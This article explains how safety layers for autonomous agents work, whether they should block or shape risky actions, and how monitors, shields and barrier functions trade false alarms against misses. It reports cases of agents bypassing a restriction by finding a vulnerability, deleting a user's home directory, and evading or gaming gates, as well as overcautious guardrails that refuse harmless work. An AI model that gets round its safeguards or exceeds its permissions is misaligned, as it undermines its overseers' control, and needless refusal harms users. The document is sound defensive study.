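# Should a safety layer block an autonomous agent's risky actions or only shape them?

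## What a safety layer can do to a risky action

A safety layer can change or refuse an autonomous agent's actions before they take effect. The agent may be a program that runs commands on a company's servers, a household robot, a self-driving car or the controller of an insulin pump. The layer is separate from the agent's policy, which is the rule or trained model that picks the agent's next action, so a fault in the policy does not by itself disable the layer. Control engineers tend to call the layer a safety filter, and researchers who work on language-model agents tend to call it a guardrail. The people who build these layers disagree about what they should do when an action looks risky. A layer can block the action by refusing to execute it, or shape it by letting it go ahead smaller, slower, later or less often.

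### Propose, score, decide

The basic loop is much the same in all these systems. The agent proposes an action. A monitor examines the proposal, usually along with what the agent has done so far, and produces a risk score that estimates how likely the action is to cause harm. The safety layer uses the score to choose a response, and the agent then proposes its next action. Choosing the response this way is called risk gating. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the term for a controller that keeps its ordinary choice while the estimated risk is clearly below a threshold and changes it once the estimate is clearly above.

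*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that takes in the task, the history and the proposed action, and returns PASS, HOLD or BLOCK. It computes one score for immediate hazards, such as a command that deletes files, and another for risk that builds up over a run. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it, though each step looks routine on its own. A high immediate score leads to BLOCK. A high combined score leads to HOLD, which interrupts the run for more cautious handling.

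Control engineers add a fallback policy, which software guardrails often lack. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines a safety filter as having a monitor, a scheme for overriding the agent, and a fallback policy that can keep the machine inside a safe set of states. The safety guarantee holds only if the machine starts in a state from which the fallback policy can keep it safe. DreamGuard has no such fallback; it stops actions but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, does not generate safe replacements.

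Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the loop in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can read files and edit inside the project folder without a check. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, since a persuasive one might win approval for a bad command. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, then re-examines anything it flagged in a slower pass with written reasoning. When it refuses a command, the agent receives the reason and may try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

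### From letting it through to ending the run

A safety layer has several possible responses between approval and shutdown. The table lists them in rough order of force, using the example of an operations agent (a program that looks after a company's servers) that proposes to restart 400 machines at once.

| Response | What happens to the command | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | All 400 machines restart now | Neither |
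| Delay | The restart waits ten minutes, or until a person approves it | Shaping |
| Throttle | The restart runs, but the agent may issue only a few such commands an hour | Shaping |
| Reduce size or speed | Ten machines restart, then the next ten | Shaping |
| Substitute another action | A health check runs on the machines instead | Depends on the substitute |
| Refuse, and let the agent retry | Nothing restarts, and the agent proposes something else | Blocking |
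| End the run | Nothing restarts, and the session closes | Blocking |

A retry gate refuses one action and lets the agent propose another. Claude Code's classifier works this way until it reaches its limit. So does the action gate in *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robots. A rejected action stays blocked, but the gate cannot end the task, so the robot's planner has to choose another action. A stopping gate ends the whole run. OpenAI describes a monitor that reads an agent's whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user.

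Computer-security theorists developed a similar classification long before language-model agents existed. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) classified program monitors by what each can do to a stream of actions: only halt the program, halt it or suppress single actions, halt it or insert actions, or do all of these. A more forceful intervention is not necessarily a more capable one. For example, if a rule requires a program to release any resource within ten steps of acquiring it, a monitor that can only halt the program leaves the resource held forever, while a monitor that can insert actions can release it. Halting an operations agent halfway through a database migration raises the same problem.

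Many recent designs combine several responses and choose among them by severity. *NEXUS* (2026), a runtime monitor for agents that use software tools, blocks a plan that contains several critical violations. If there is exactly one, NEXUS uses a risk score to decide whether to block the plan or ask the user to confirm it. It sends plans with medium-severity violations back for revision. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) also considers whether the harm can be prevented. Its gate rejects a command that poses a severe hazard no condition can prevent, such as throwing a knife at a person, and defers if it is unknown whether a severe hazard is preventable. Commands that pass go ahead under a "safety contract", a set of conditions on how the robot carries them out.

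The line between blocking and shaping is blurry. A speed limit of zero is a block, and so is a wait for an approval that nobody gives. A throttle of 100 commands an hour shapes the run as a whole, but it blocks the 101st command until the hour is up. Some methods that look gradual also switch on abruptly. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most safety filters intervene in a binary way. They replace the action or project it, which means swapping it for a nearby action that satisfies the safety condition, but only once the safety margin falls to a threshold. A workable rule is that the layer has shaped an action if some recognisable version of it is carried out, and has blocked it otherwise. Whatever happens in place of a blocked action is the fallback action.

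That fallback can carry risk of its own. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and freeze the robot while it was still holding the pan. The paper's preferred design widens the clearance around the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, slows the arm and puts the pan down further away. The example is hypothetical and has not been tested in a trial, but its point about stopping is hard to dispute. Vehicles have the same problem, since simply switching off a car on a motorway is dangerous. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore treats ending the run as a manoeuvre that brings the car to a "minimal risk condition",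 such as a safe stop on the shoulder.

### Harm that comes with a probability

A stochastic hazard is a source of harm that an action triggers with some probability. Describing one requires at least the probability per action, the severity of the harm, and how reversible it is. The word "risk" blurs these. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists technical uses in which it means the unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its statistical expectation (probability multiplied by severity). A frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe can have the same expectation, although only the nuisance leaves a chance to learn and repair.

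In practice, people often combine severity and reversibility in one scale. When Anthropic graded real sessions for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it used a harm scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all the source code, scores 10.

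The probability is usually the least reliable of the three numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. A safety layer mostly works under uncertainty. Its score may not be a probability, even if it lies between 0 and 1.

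A rule against any action that could cause harm would forbid almost every action. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a rights-violating harm can be and still violate someone's rights. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, considers the strictest answer, that any increase in the probability counts. Under that answer, nobody could drive a car. The opposite rule, which forbids only actions that are certain to cause harm, fails as badly because it would allow every action whose harm is a matter of chance. Ligatti and colleagues describe a formal counterpart to the strict rule, a monitor that outputs nothing. It enforces any policy that permits doing nothing, but it is seldom useful. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on personal computers, starts from the same idea and aims at "bounded usefulness".

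Flat prohibitions still exist for narrow kinds of action. Claude Code now has "hard denies", and its classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for it. Such rules forbid specific types of action rather than every action with some chance of harm.

### A task of 200 commands

Suppose the operations agent runs 100 commands an hour, a task takes 200 commands, and each command carries a 0.1% chance of harm. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.) If the commands are independent, the chance that a whole task passes without harm is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, so the chance of at least one harm is

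1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

The agent's chance of issuing at least one harmful command therefore depends on how much of its work is counted. The chance is 0.1% per action, about 9.5% per hour, and 18% per task. Over a forty-hour week of such work, or 4,000 commands, it exceeds 98%, and the expected number of harmful commands is four. A safety layer that evaluates one command at a time accounts only for the 0.1% risk.

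The 18% figure assumes that harms are independent. Suppose instead that the 0.1% came entirely from one task in a thousand, in which the agent mistook the production servers for test servers and every command did damage. The expected number of harms per task would still be 0.2, but the chance of at least one harm in a task would fall to 0.1%, and the rare bad task would bring 200 harms. If no task ever had more than one harm, the chance of a harm in a task would be 20%. So 18% is close to the worst case for how often a task goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how much harm a bad task does.

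Long runs are dangerous even if violations at different steps aren't independent. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) models an agent that meets one safety-critical opportunity after another. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity, given everything that has happened so far, never drops below some fixed floor, a violation becomes almost certain as the opportunities continue. This result doesn't apply to the run with the mistaken servers, where a single harmless command would show that the whole run was harmless. The analysis also allows the chance of a violation to rise during a run, since a longer context can make the agent less likely to follow a safety instruction that is still in view, so a constant 0.1% may well understate the risk.

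### False alarms and misses

A safety layer can raise a false alarm, by intervening on an action that would have done no harm, or it can miss a harmful action and let it through. Ligatti and colleagues set two ideals for a monitor: soundness, which means that everything that comes out obeys the policy, and transparency, which means that the monitor doesn't change the meaning of valid runs. A miss violates soundness, and a false alarm violates transparency. Even a delay can count as interference if the program needs an answer before it can go on.

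When a score is imperfect, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic reports that the quick first pass of its own classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions.

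Whether 0.4% is low again depends on whether one counts commands or whole tasks. If the operations agent met false alarms at that rate, a task of 200 commands would have a 55% chance of at least one. A gate that stops the task at an alarm would therefore end more than half of such tasks needlessly, while a gate that retries would, by Anthropic's account, add a single retry per false alarm. Lin and colleagues set their thresholds by whole runs. They take the highest score that each known-safe run reaches and set the limit so that only a chosen share of these runs would trigger an alarm at any point.

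### Three positions

Advocates of blocking hold that the layer should refuse any action whose risk score passes a limit, because a smaller or slower version of an irreversible harm is often still irreversible. Advocates of shaping would let most risky actions proceed in a reduced form, because refusal has drawbacks and dangers of its own and the score is too rough for all-or-nothing decisions. Advocates of circuit breakers, which are controls that watch a run over time, would let actions proceed until accumulated signs of trouble pass a limit. The breaker would then stop them and allow them again only under stated conditions.

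Much of the disagreement is about facts. If the operations agent runs at half speed, it may do less harm, or it may do the same harm over four hours instead of two. An agent that is refused may find a safer route, try the same action again, or look for a way around the gate. The score may be accurate enough to act on, or so inaccurate that most of the refused commands are harmless. It also matters whether the harm comes in degrees. Restarting ten servers by mistake is better than restarting 400, but a password leaked to one stranger may be as compromised as one leaked to a thousand.

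## The case for blocking

Advocates of blocking start with irreversible harms. In one trial from *LEASH*, a person told a robot arm to put a phone into a bowl of water, and Claude Opus 5.5, the language model controlling the arm, did so. A safety layer that only slowed the arm would have delayed the damage by a few seconds without preventing it.

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a harm of size L, and refusing it wastes time worth c. Allowing the action has an expected loss of pL, so refusing is better once p is above c/L. If refusing wastes one minute and the harm would waste 10,000, that threshold is 0.01%. Shaping the action adds a loss of s but removes a share k of the expected harm, so its expected loss is s + (1 − k)pL. If the harm is all-or-nothing and slowing the action leaves it just as likely, k is zero. Shaping then has an expected loss of s + pL, which is worse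 than allowing the action unchanged, so it is never the best of the three options.

This calculation can change if slowing the agent gives a person time to step in, which makes k positive, or if refusal is itself dangerous, as it would be for the robot holding a hot pan.

### Advice is not enforcement

Advocates of blocking argue that telling an agent not to do dangerous things, either in its instructions or through training, only works if the agent obeys. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build programming agents. One described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents filled their contexts (the text a model can take in at once), lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

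The paper recommends enforcing high-risk rules below the level of the prompt, for example by intercepting the agent's commands, giving it as little access as possible, and requiring a person's approval. In a follow-up survey of 80 practitioners, 80.8% rated this effective. The survey recorded opinions rather than measured results, and the deleted directory is one person's story. Still, the failure happened without bad intent, because the agent could no longer see the relevant instructions.

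Moving a rule out of the prompt isn't enough if the agent can get around it. Another interviewee told Lyu and colleagues about an agent that wrote scripts for nearly an hour until it found a vulnerability and bypassed a restriction on broadcasting messages. Kim and colleagues want enforcement to be "non-bypassable", which means every plan and command has to pass through the safety layer before it reaches the robot's motors. They accept that training improves a model's typical behaviour. But a well-trained model can still meet a situation unlike anything in its training, and without such a layer, nothing outside the model stops the action if it chooses badly.

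This position paper argues from examples, and its argument supports an external layer more than it supports blocking. A speed limiter wired into the motors is as hard to bypass as a veto. The paper's own design rejects a plan only when necessary and otherwise makes the smallest change that keeps the robot's movement safe. The case for blocking in particular also depends on the claim that engineers can verify a rule about which actions to forbid. The best support for that claim comes from work on shields.

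### How a shield works

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding it for good results, so during training the agent will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a "shield" that removes unsafe actions during and after training.

To build a shield, an engineer needs a precise safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm then treats safety as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model permits. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that the algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks these first, then marks every state in which the environment can force a move into a marked state, whatever the agent does. It repeats this second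 step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is an unmarked state.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second and 0 to 1 litre flows out. The valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds, so opening it may add 6 litres before the controller can close it again. A rule based only on the current level, without allowing for this delay, would therefore react too late. From 93 litres the worst case is 99, but from 94 it is 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93.

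The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second arrangement works even for an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. However, an agent trained with this kind of shield may keep choosing unsafe actions because the shield has always replaced them. In that case, the shield has to stay in place after training.

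The paper proves that an agent behind one of its shields never breaks the safety rule, and that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Neither proof depends on what the agent has learned. The water-tank game has 602 states, so an engineer can check all of it without looking inside the neural network that picks the actions.

Both proofs depend on the model, though. If the tank has a leak that the model leaves out, the shield may let the tank run dry. Könighofer and colleagues point out that any shield's guarantee is relative to the model of the world.

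### From worst cases to probabilities

Planning for the worst case can rule out too much. Könighofer and colleagues describe a delivery drone flying between buildings in a wind that sometimes pushes it off course. In one cell of their map, flying east always hits a building, and flying north hits one only if a gust diverts the drone. A worst-case shield keeps the drone out of that cell, however rare the gusts are.

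A probabilistic shield calculates how likely each action is to end badly. It gives every unsafe state a risk of 1 and works out the rest step by step:

risk of action a in state s, with h steps left = sum over next states s′ of [P(s′ | s, a) × lowest risk available in s′ with h − 1 steps left]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The shield forbids the action if its risk is above a limit ε. Suppose gusts divert the drone 5% of the time. Flying north then has a risk of at least 5%, and a shield with a 10% limit might allow it. The limit h on the number of steps matters because almost any small risk becomes a near-certainty if the drone flies forever. A designer might set h to the mission length or battery life.

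The formula uses the lowest risk available at each later step, so it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. An agent seeking a reward may not do this.

Someone also has to supply the probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that writes the whole model of a small simulated world, such as a slippery path beside lava, with one function call. No such function exists for a company's servers. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities from recordings of an agent's past runs. In its household example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from the state "in the kitchen, stove off" led to the stove being on, so the model gives that step a probability of about 17%. The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a limit. In household tasks, its strictest setting, which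 halts the agent, cut unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent finished fewer tasks. A model estimated from past runs can also be wrong about situations that were rare in those runs, which may include the dangerous ones.

### When no action passes

The limit ε is an absolute threshold because it stays the same whatever the alternatives are. A relative threshold depends on the risk of the safest available action. It might, for example, allow any action with up to twice that risk. The table applies both rules to three invented situations, each with three possible actions.

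| Risks of the three actions | Absolute limit of 5% | Relative limit of twice the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.03%, 4% | Allows all three | Allows only the first |
| 1%, 1.5%, 20% | Allows the first two | Allows the first two |
| 30%, 40%, 90% | Allows none | Allows the first two |

In the first row, the relative rule forbids an action with a 0.03% risk, which most people would ignore. In the last row, the absolute rule forbids every action, while the relative rule permits one with a 40% risk. A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action, but it doesn't guarantee how safe the remaining actions are.

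Könighofer and colleagues point out that no one can compute a shield if no safe action exists. They suggest lowering the safety requirement where possible. If a machine still ends up outside its safe states, they suggest either taking a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or permitting only the safest action left. This combines the two rules by applying an absolute limit until no action meets it, then allowing the least bad one.

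How much this matters depends on whether the agent can safely do nothing. Unlike a drone in flight, an agent that drafts emails nearly always can, so an absolute limit rarely leaves it without a safe option.

### A backup controller that takes over

Control engineers have an older design, called Simplex or run-time assurance, for machines that cannot simply stop. A sophisticated but unverified controller normally runs the machine. A switch hands control to a much simpler, verified backup controller in time for the backup to bring the machine to safety.

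For example, suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its backup controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the switch checks the road every half-second, the car can cover another 10 metres before the next check. The backup therefore has to take over once an obstacle is within 50 metres, assuming that the main controller can't speed up in between. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

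Simplex is attractive because engineers need to verify only the backup and the switch. The main controller can be a neural network that its owners retrain every week, and the safety argument stays the same. Simplex is a more drastic form of blocking than a shield because it temporarily takes away all of the agent's control, while a shield removes some actions and lets the agent choose among the rest.

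Like the shield, the design depends on a correct model. On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop, so a switch at 50 metres would be much too late. As with any fallback policy, the guarantee also holds only from states in which the backup can keep the machine safe, and software agents often have no such backup.

### Blocking when nobody knows the true risk

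Shields and backup controllers both need a trusted model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask what a blocker can guarantee without one. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions may understate a danger that only the right member sees, but using the most pessimistic prediction cannot.

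Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the guardrail ignores those that the evidence has made very improbable. It works in four steps:

1. Rank the theories by their probability given the evidence so far.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Calculate how likely the proposed action is to cause harm under each theory it has kept.
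4. Refuse the action if the highest of these figures is above a limit C.

The main theorem concerns the third step. Suppose α is less than δ × P, where P is the probability the guardrail assigned to the true theory before any evidence. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every moment, the true chance of harm is no higher than the highest estimate among the kept theories. The evidence doesn't have to consist of independent samples, which matters because an agent's own choices affect what it sees.

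The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the guardrail's list and starts with a probability above zero, that the guardrail can calculate the probabilities exactly, and that someone has specified what counts as harm. With independent samples, a simpler version of the guardrail needs only one cautious theory once it has seen enough data, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

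The guarantee makes the safety layer very cautious, as the paper's experiment shows. An agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. If a payout exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most rewarding choices are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 theories about how the payouts work, all equally probable at the start. For a 95% guarantee, α must therefore be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. The layer can then block an action because of a single pessimistic theory with barely that share of the probability.

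Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little, even when the limit C was generous. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the agent died often. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories. The theorem gives no guarantee here once α is above 1/1,024, so it probably doesn't cover the settings that worked tolerably well.

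The paper lists overcaution first among its open problems and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it. It also raises the question of how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the neural network that estimates risk. The guardrail is better seen as a proof of what caution can guarantee in principle than as something a company could install.

### Three gates on a robot arm

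A robot that takes orders in ordinary language has no complete model of the kitchen and no manageable list of theories about it. *LEASH* instead relies on the judgment of a fast "decision model", which answers a fixed question with a score rather than text. The model uses the current camera images to rate how safe something is from 0 to 1, and *LEASH* refuses anything that doesn't score above the limit.

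The system obtains this rating at three points. A task gate checks the user's instruction before planning starts and is the only gate that can end the task. An action gate checks each action proposed by the planner (the language model that controls the arm). A commit gate pauses a longer movement just before a step that may be irreversible, currently opening the gripper or pouring. This gate exists because a release that looked safe when the movement began may be unsafe by the time the arm arrives.

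In one simulated task, a person asks the robot to put a cup of water on a coaster, and a laptop is in the way. The action gate blocks a route over the laptop. The planner finds a route around it, and the commit gate checks the release above the coaster before the gripper opens.

The researchers tested the system on 92 simulated tasks, three times each. They counted potential harm as harm, so a run failed if the robot carried a knife over someone's hand, even if nobody got hurt. A run was a "safe success" if the robot did the right thing without harm, which for a dangerous instruction meant refusing it.

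| Planner (simulation) | Harm without *LEASH* | Harm with it | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |

Harm fell for every planner, and none completed fewer tasks safely. The gates added only 1.7% to the average running time for Astra and Sol. This is good evidence that an agent can stay useful when some of its actions are refused, at least if the planner can find another way to do the task.

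It is weaker evidence that the gates themselves prevented the unsafe actions. The planner and the gates all receive the same written safety policy, and the researchers did not test the gates without it because that would have taken thousands more runs. In their simulation logs, the task gate stopped about half of the unsafe instructions, and the planner, with the policy in its prompt, refused the rest. So advice helped a good deal here, even though Gemini 4 Argon seemed to ignore it in some runs.

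With *LEASH*, four of the five planners caused no harm in 13 runs each on a real robot arm, compared with two to five harmful runs without it. Thirteen runs is very few, since a planner that did harm in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 13 without any. The fifth planner, Grok 4.7, still did harm in five of its 13 runs, partly because it moved the arm unsteadily. The four harmless planners each failed to complete two tasks that put a blade near a person: moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a knife. Over-caution of this kind also appeared without the gates.

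*LEASH* meets the demand for enforcement, since no action runs without a gate's approval. Engineers can verify that the gates always apply their scores, but unlike with the water tank, they cannot verify that the scores are right. Kim and colleagues also want a guardrail to be independent of the model it checks, with separate parameters and training objectives. They concede that this is hard when both are large models that may have learned from the same data. In *LEASH* the planner and the gates also share a safety policy, so if the policy leaves out a hazard, all of them may miss it.

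### Two hundred actions just under the limit

Even perfect scores would leave a gap between the risk of one action and the risk of a whole task. Take the operations agent from earlier and give it a gate that blocks any command with a risk above 0.05%. Suppose each of the 200 commands in a task comes in just under that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − 0.9995^200 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

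Even when the gate works exactly as designed, up to 10% of tasks can still go wrong (200 × 0.05%). This upper limit holds whether or not the failures are independent.

In the slot-machine experiment, for example, one guardrail used the true probability of harm, which a real guardrail would have to estimate, so it made no estimation errors. The agent still often died when the limit was a 10% probability of harm per action. As Bengio and colleagues note, 25 actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of death.

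Könighofer and colleagues show that a shield can fail to enforce its own risk limit in the same way. In their example, an agent makes four moves and the total risk must stay within 10%. Move A is safe, and move B has a 10% chance of disaster. A shield that counts only future risk allows B every time, since the agent could still play A from then on and stay within the limit. An agent that always plays B then has a 34% chance of disaster. Forbidding B would work in this example, but elsewhere it can leave the agent with no permitted moves. The remaining option is to allow B only once.

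Suppose the operations agent starts each task with a risk budget of 1%. The safety layer subtracts the estimated risk of each command it allows, and blocks any command whose estimated risk exceeds what is left. The agent could run 20 commands at 0.05% each, or 200 at 0.005%. If each estimate is at least as high as the command's true risk given everything that has happened so far, the chance of any harm during the task is at most 1%, even if the commands are not independent.

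Könighofer and colleagues object that this kind of rule tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and that it penalises an agent for risks that turned out fine. The objection has some merit, since after 150 harmless commands the layer may refuse one that is no more dangerous than it would have been at the start. But to guarantee a limit on risk for the whole task, the layer has to count earlier risks, or it will allow the same risk again and again. A designer who guarantees only a limit per action doesn't need a running total.

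A budget can also run out partway through a task, for example when only half the servers have been updated, so the designer should reserve some of it for bringing the task to a safe stop. Someone also has to decide what period the budget covers. At 200 commands a task and 100 an hour, the agent finishes 20 tasks in a forty-hour week. If each task carries the full 1% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm in the week is about 18%.

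## The case for shaping

Advocates of shaping point out that almost every useful action carries some risk, so a layer that can only allow or refuse needs a cutoff. If it refuses anything with a risk score above 0.25, an action that scores 0.249 goes ahead in full and one that scores 0.251 doesn't happen at all, although few scores are accurate to three decimal places. If the layer instead slows each action by a percentage that matches its score, such as 25% for a score of 0.25, an error of 0.02 in the score changes the speed by only 2% of its full value. The task also continues, and the machine doesn't lurch between full speed and a standstill.

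Whether a reduced action is the best choice depends on how the harm grows with the size of the action. Suppose a robot arm's work is worth b per unit of speed v, and with probability p it hits something and does harm Lv², because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. The net value is

bv − pLv², which is highest at v = b/(2pL).

If the collision probability doubles, the best speed halves, but it never falls to zero. Halving the speed gives up half the work and removes three-quarters of the expected harm. If harm grew only in proportion to speed, the net value would be (b − pL)v, and the best choice would always be either full speed or a standstill. The case for shaping is therefore strongest where harm grows faster than benefit. Restarting 400 servers is one example, because users may not notice ten missing servers but will notice 400. Leaking a password is not, because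 the harm is all-or-nothing.

Safety rules for factory robots already use the link between speed and energy. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes a rule that lets a moving robot touch a person as long as the energy it transfers stays below a threshold. Engineers convert that threshold into a speed limit.

### A price for risk

Researchers often model an agent as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for unsafe events and a limit d on that cost. The goal is then to find the policy with

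the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this approach's popularity partly to convenience. Costs add up over a run just as rewards do, so engineers can estimate both with the same methods.

A common way to solve the problem is to fold the limit into the goal, using a number λ called a Lagrange multiplier:

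maximise expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". During training, the algorithm raises λ when the measured cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. Suppose each harmful command by the operations agent has a cost of 1, and λ has settled at 50 minutes of saved time. A shortcut that adds a 1% chance of harm is then worth taking if it saves more than half a minute, and a large enough reward can justify any command.

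This method limits the average harm over many runs, but not how that harm is distributed among them. A limit of 0.2 harms per task, for example, accepts both the operations agent with a 0.1% risk on every command and the one that ruins a single task in a thousand. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes stricter versions, in which the total harm has to stay below the limit in every run, or the harm from each step has to stay below its own limit. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls limits on each step "indispensable in accident and damage avoidance". But a hard limit on each step rules out some actions entirely, which amounts to blocking them.

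The penalty weight λ can also oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ reacts late, staying too low while violations pile up and then overshooting, so the agent alternates between breaking the limit and being far too cautious. The paper adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and takes effect at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who made the weight respond to the current violation and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated total. So a method meant to make caution proportionate can still produce abrupt changes, at least during training.

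Because a learned price works by changing the agent's policy, it also can't replace a separate safety layer.

### The smallest change that keeps a machine safe

A control barrier function can shape actions from outside the policy. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it with a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter permits an action only if

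rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. Some older methods required that h never fall anywhere, which would stop a robot from ever moving closer to an obstacle.

Take a robot that moves at whatever speed its controller commands, and a fixed obstacle at distance d. The robot must stay at least d_min away, so h = d − d_min. If it approaches at speed v, then h falls at the rate v. With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes

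v ≤ γ(d − d_min).

The table uses γ = 0.5 per second and d_min = 0.5 metres.

| Distance to obstacle | Speed limit | Result if the agent proposes 0.8 m/s | Result if it proposes 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Stops | Stops |

The filter leaves an action alone if it meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does. It limits only movement towards the obstacle, so the robot can drive past at full speed. At 0.5 metres the limit is zero, so shaping amounts to blocking any further approach. A robot that always approaches at the limit never quite reaches that distance, because the remaining gap halves every 1.4 seconds. If something pushes the robot to 0.4 metres, the limit becomes negative and the robot has to back away at 0.05 m/s. Ames and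 colleagues point out that this pull back towards the safe set is useful in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a machine out of it.

The choice of γ determines how early the filter acts. With γ = 2, the robot could travel at 4 m/s when it is 2.5 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 8 m/s², compared with 0.5 m/s² in the example above. If a real arm can't brake that hard, as may be the case, the example is wrong to assume that the robot instantly follows its speed command. With a very large γ, the filter doesn't intervene until the last moment and then stops the agent, so adjusting γ covers most of the range between shaping and blocking. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) build on this idea by starting with a kind of filter that typically intervenes only at the edge of a safe set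 and adding one parameter that controls how strongly it intervenes before the edge.

The same rule could govern the operations agent. Suppose the service needs at least 300 of its 400 servers, and the layer limits restarts per minute to a tenth of the number of healthy servers above 300. It would allow ten restarts a minute with all 400 healthy, five with 350, and none with 300. This works because engineers can count healthy servers and the count falls gradually. For a command that might publish a password, they have no similar quantity to measure before the harm occurs.

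Ames and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in the safe set stays there if the controller always meets the condition and is reasonably smooth. Like the proofs for shields, this one needs a correct model. Every state the machine can reach must also have at least one action that meets the condition.

### When the disturbances are random

A gust of wind or a slipping wheel can move a machine further than its model predicts. If engineers know the largest possible disturbance, they can add a safety margin for it. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that such a limit is rarely known in practice and that relying on one leads to overly conservative behaviour.

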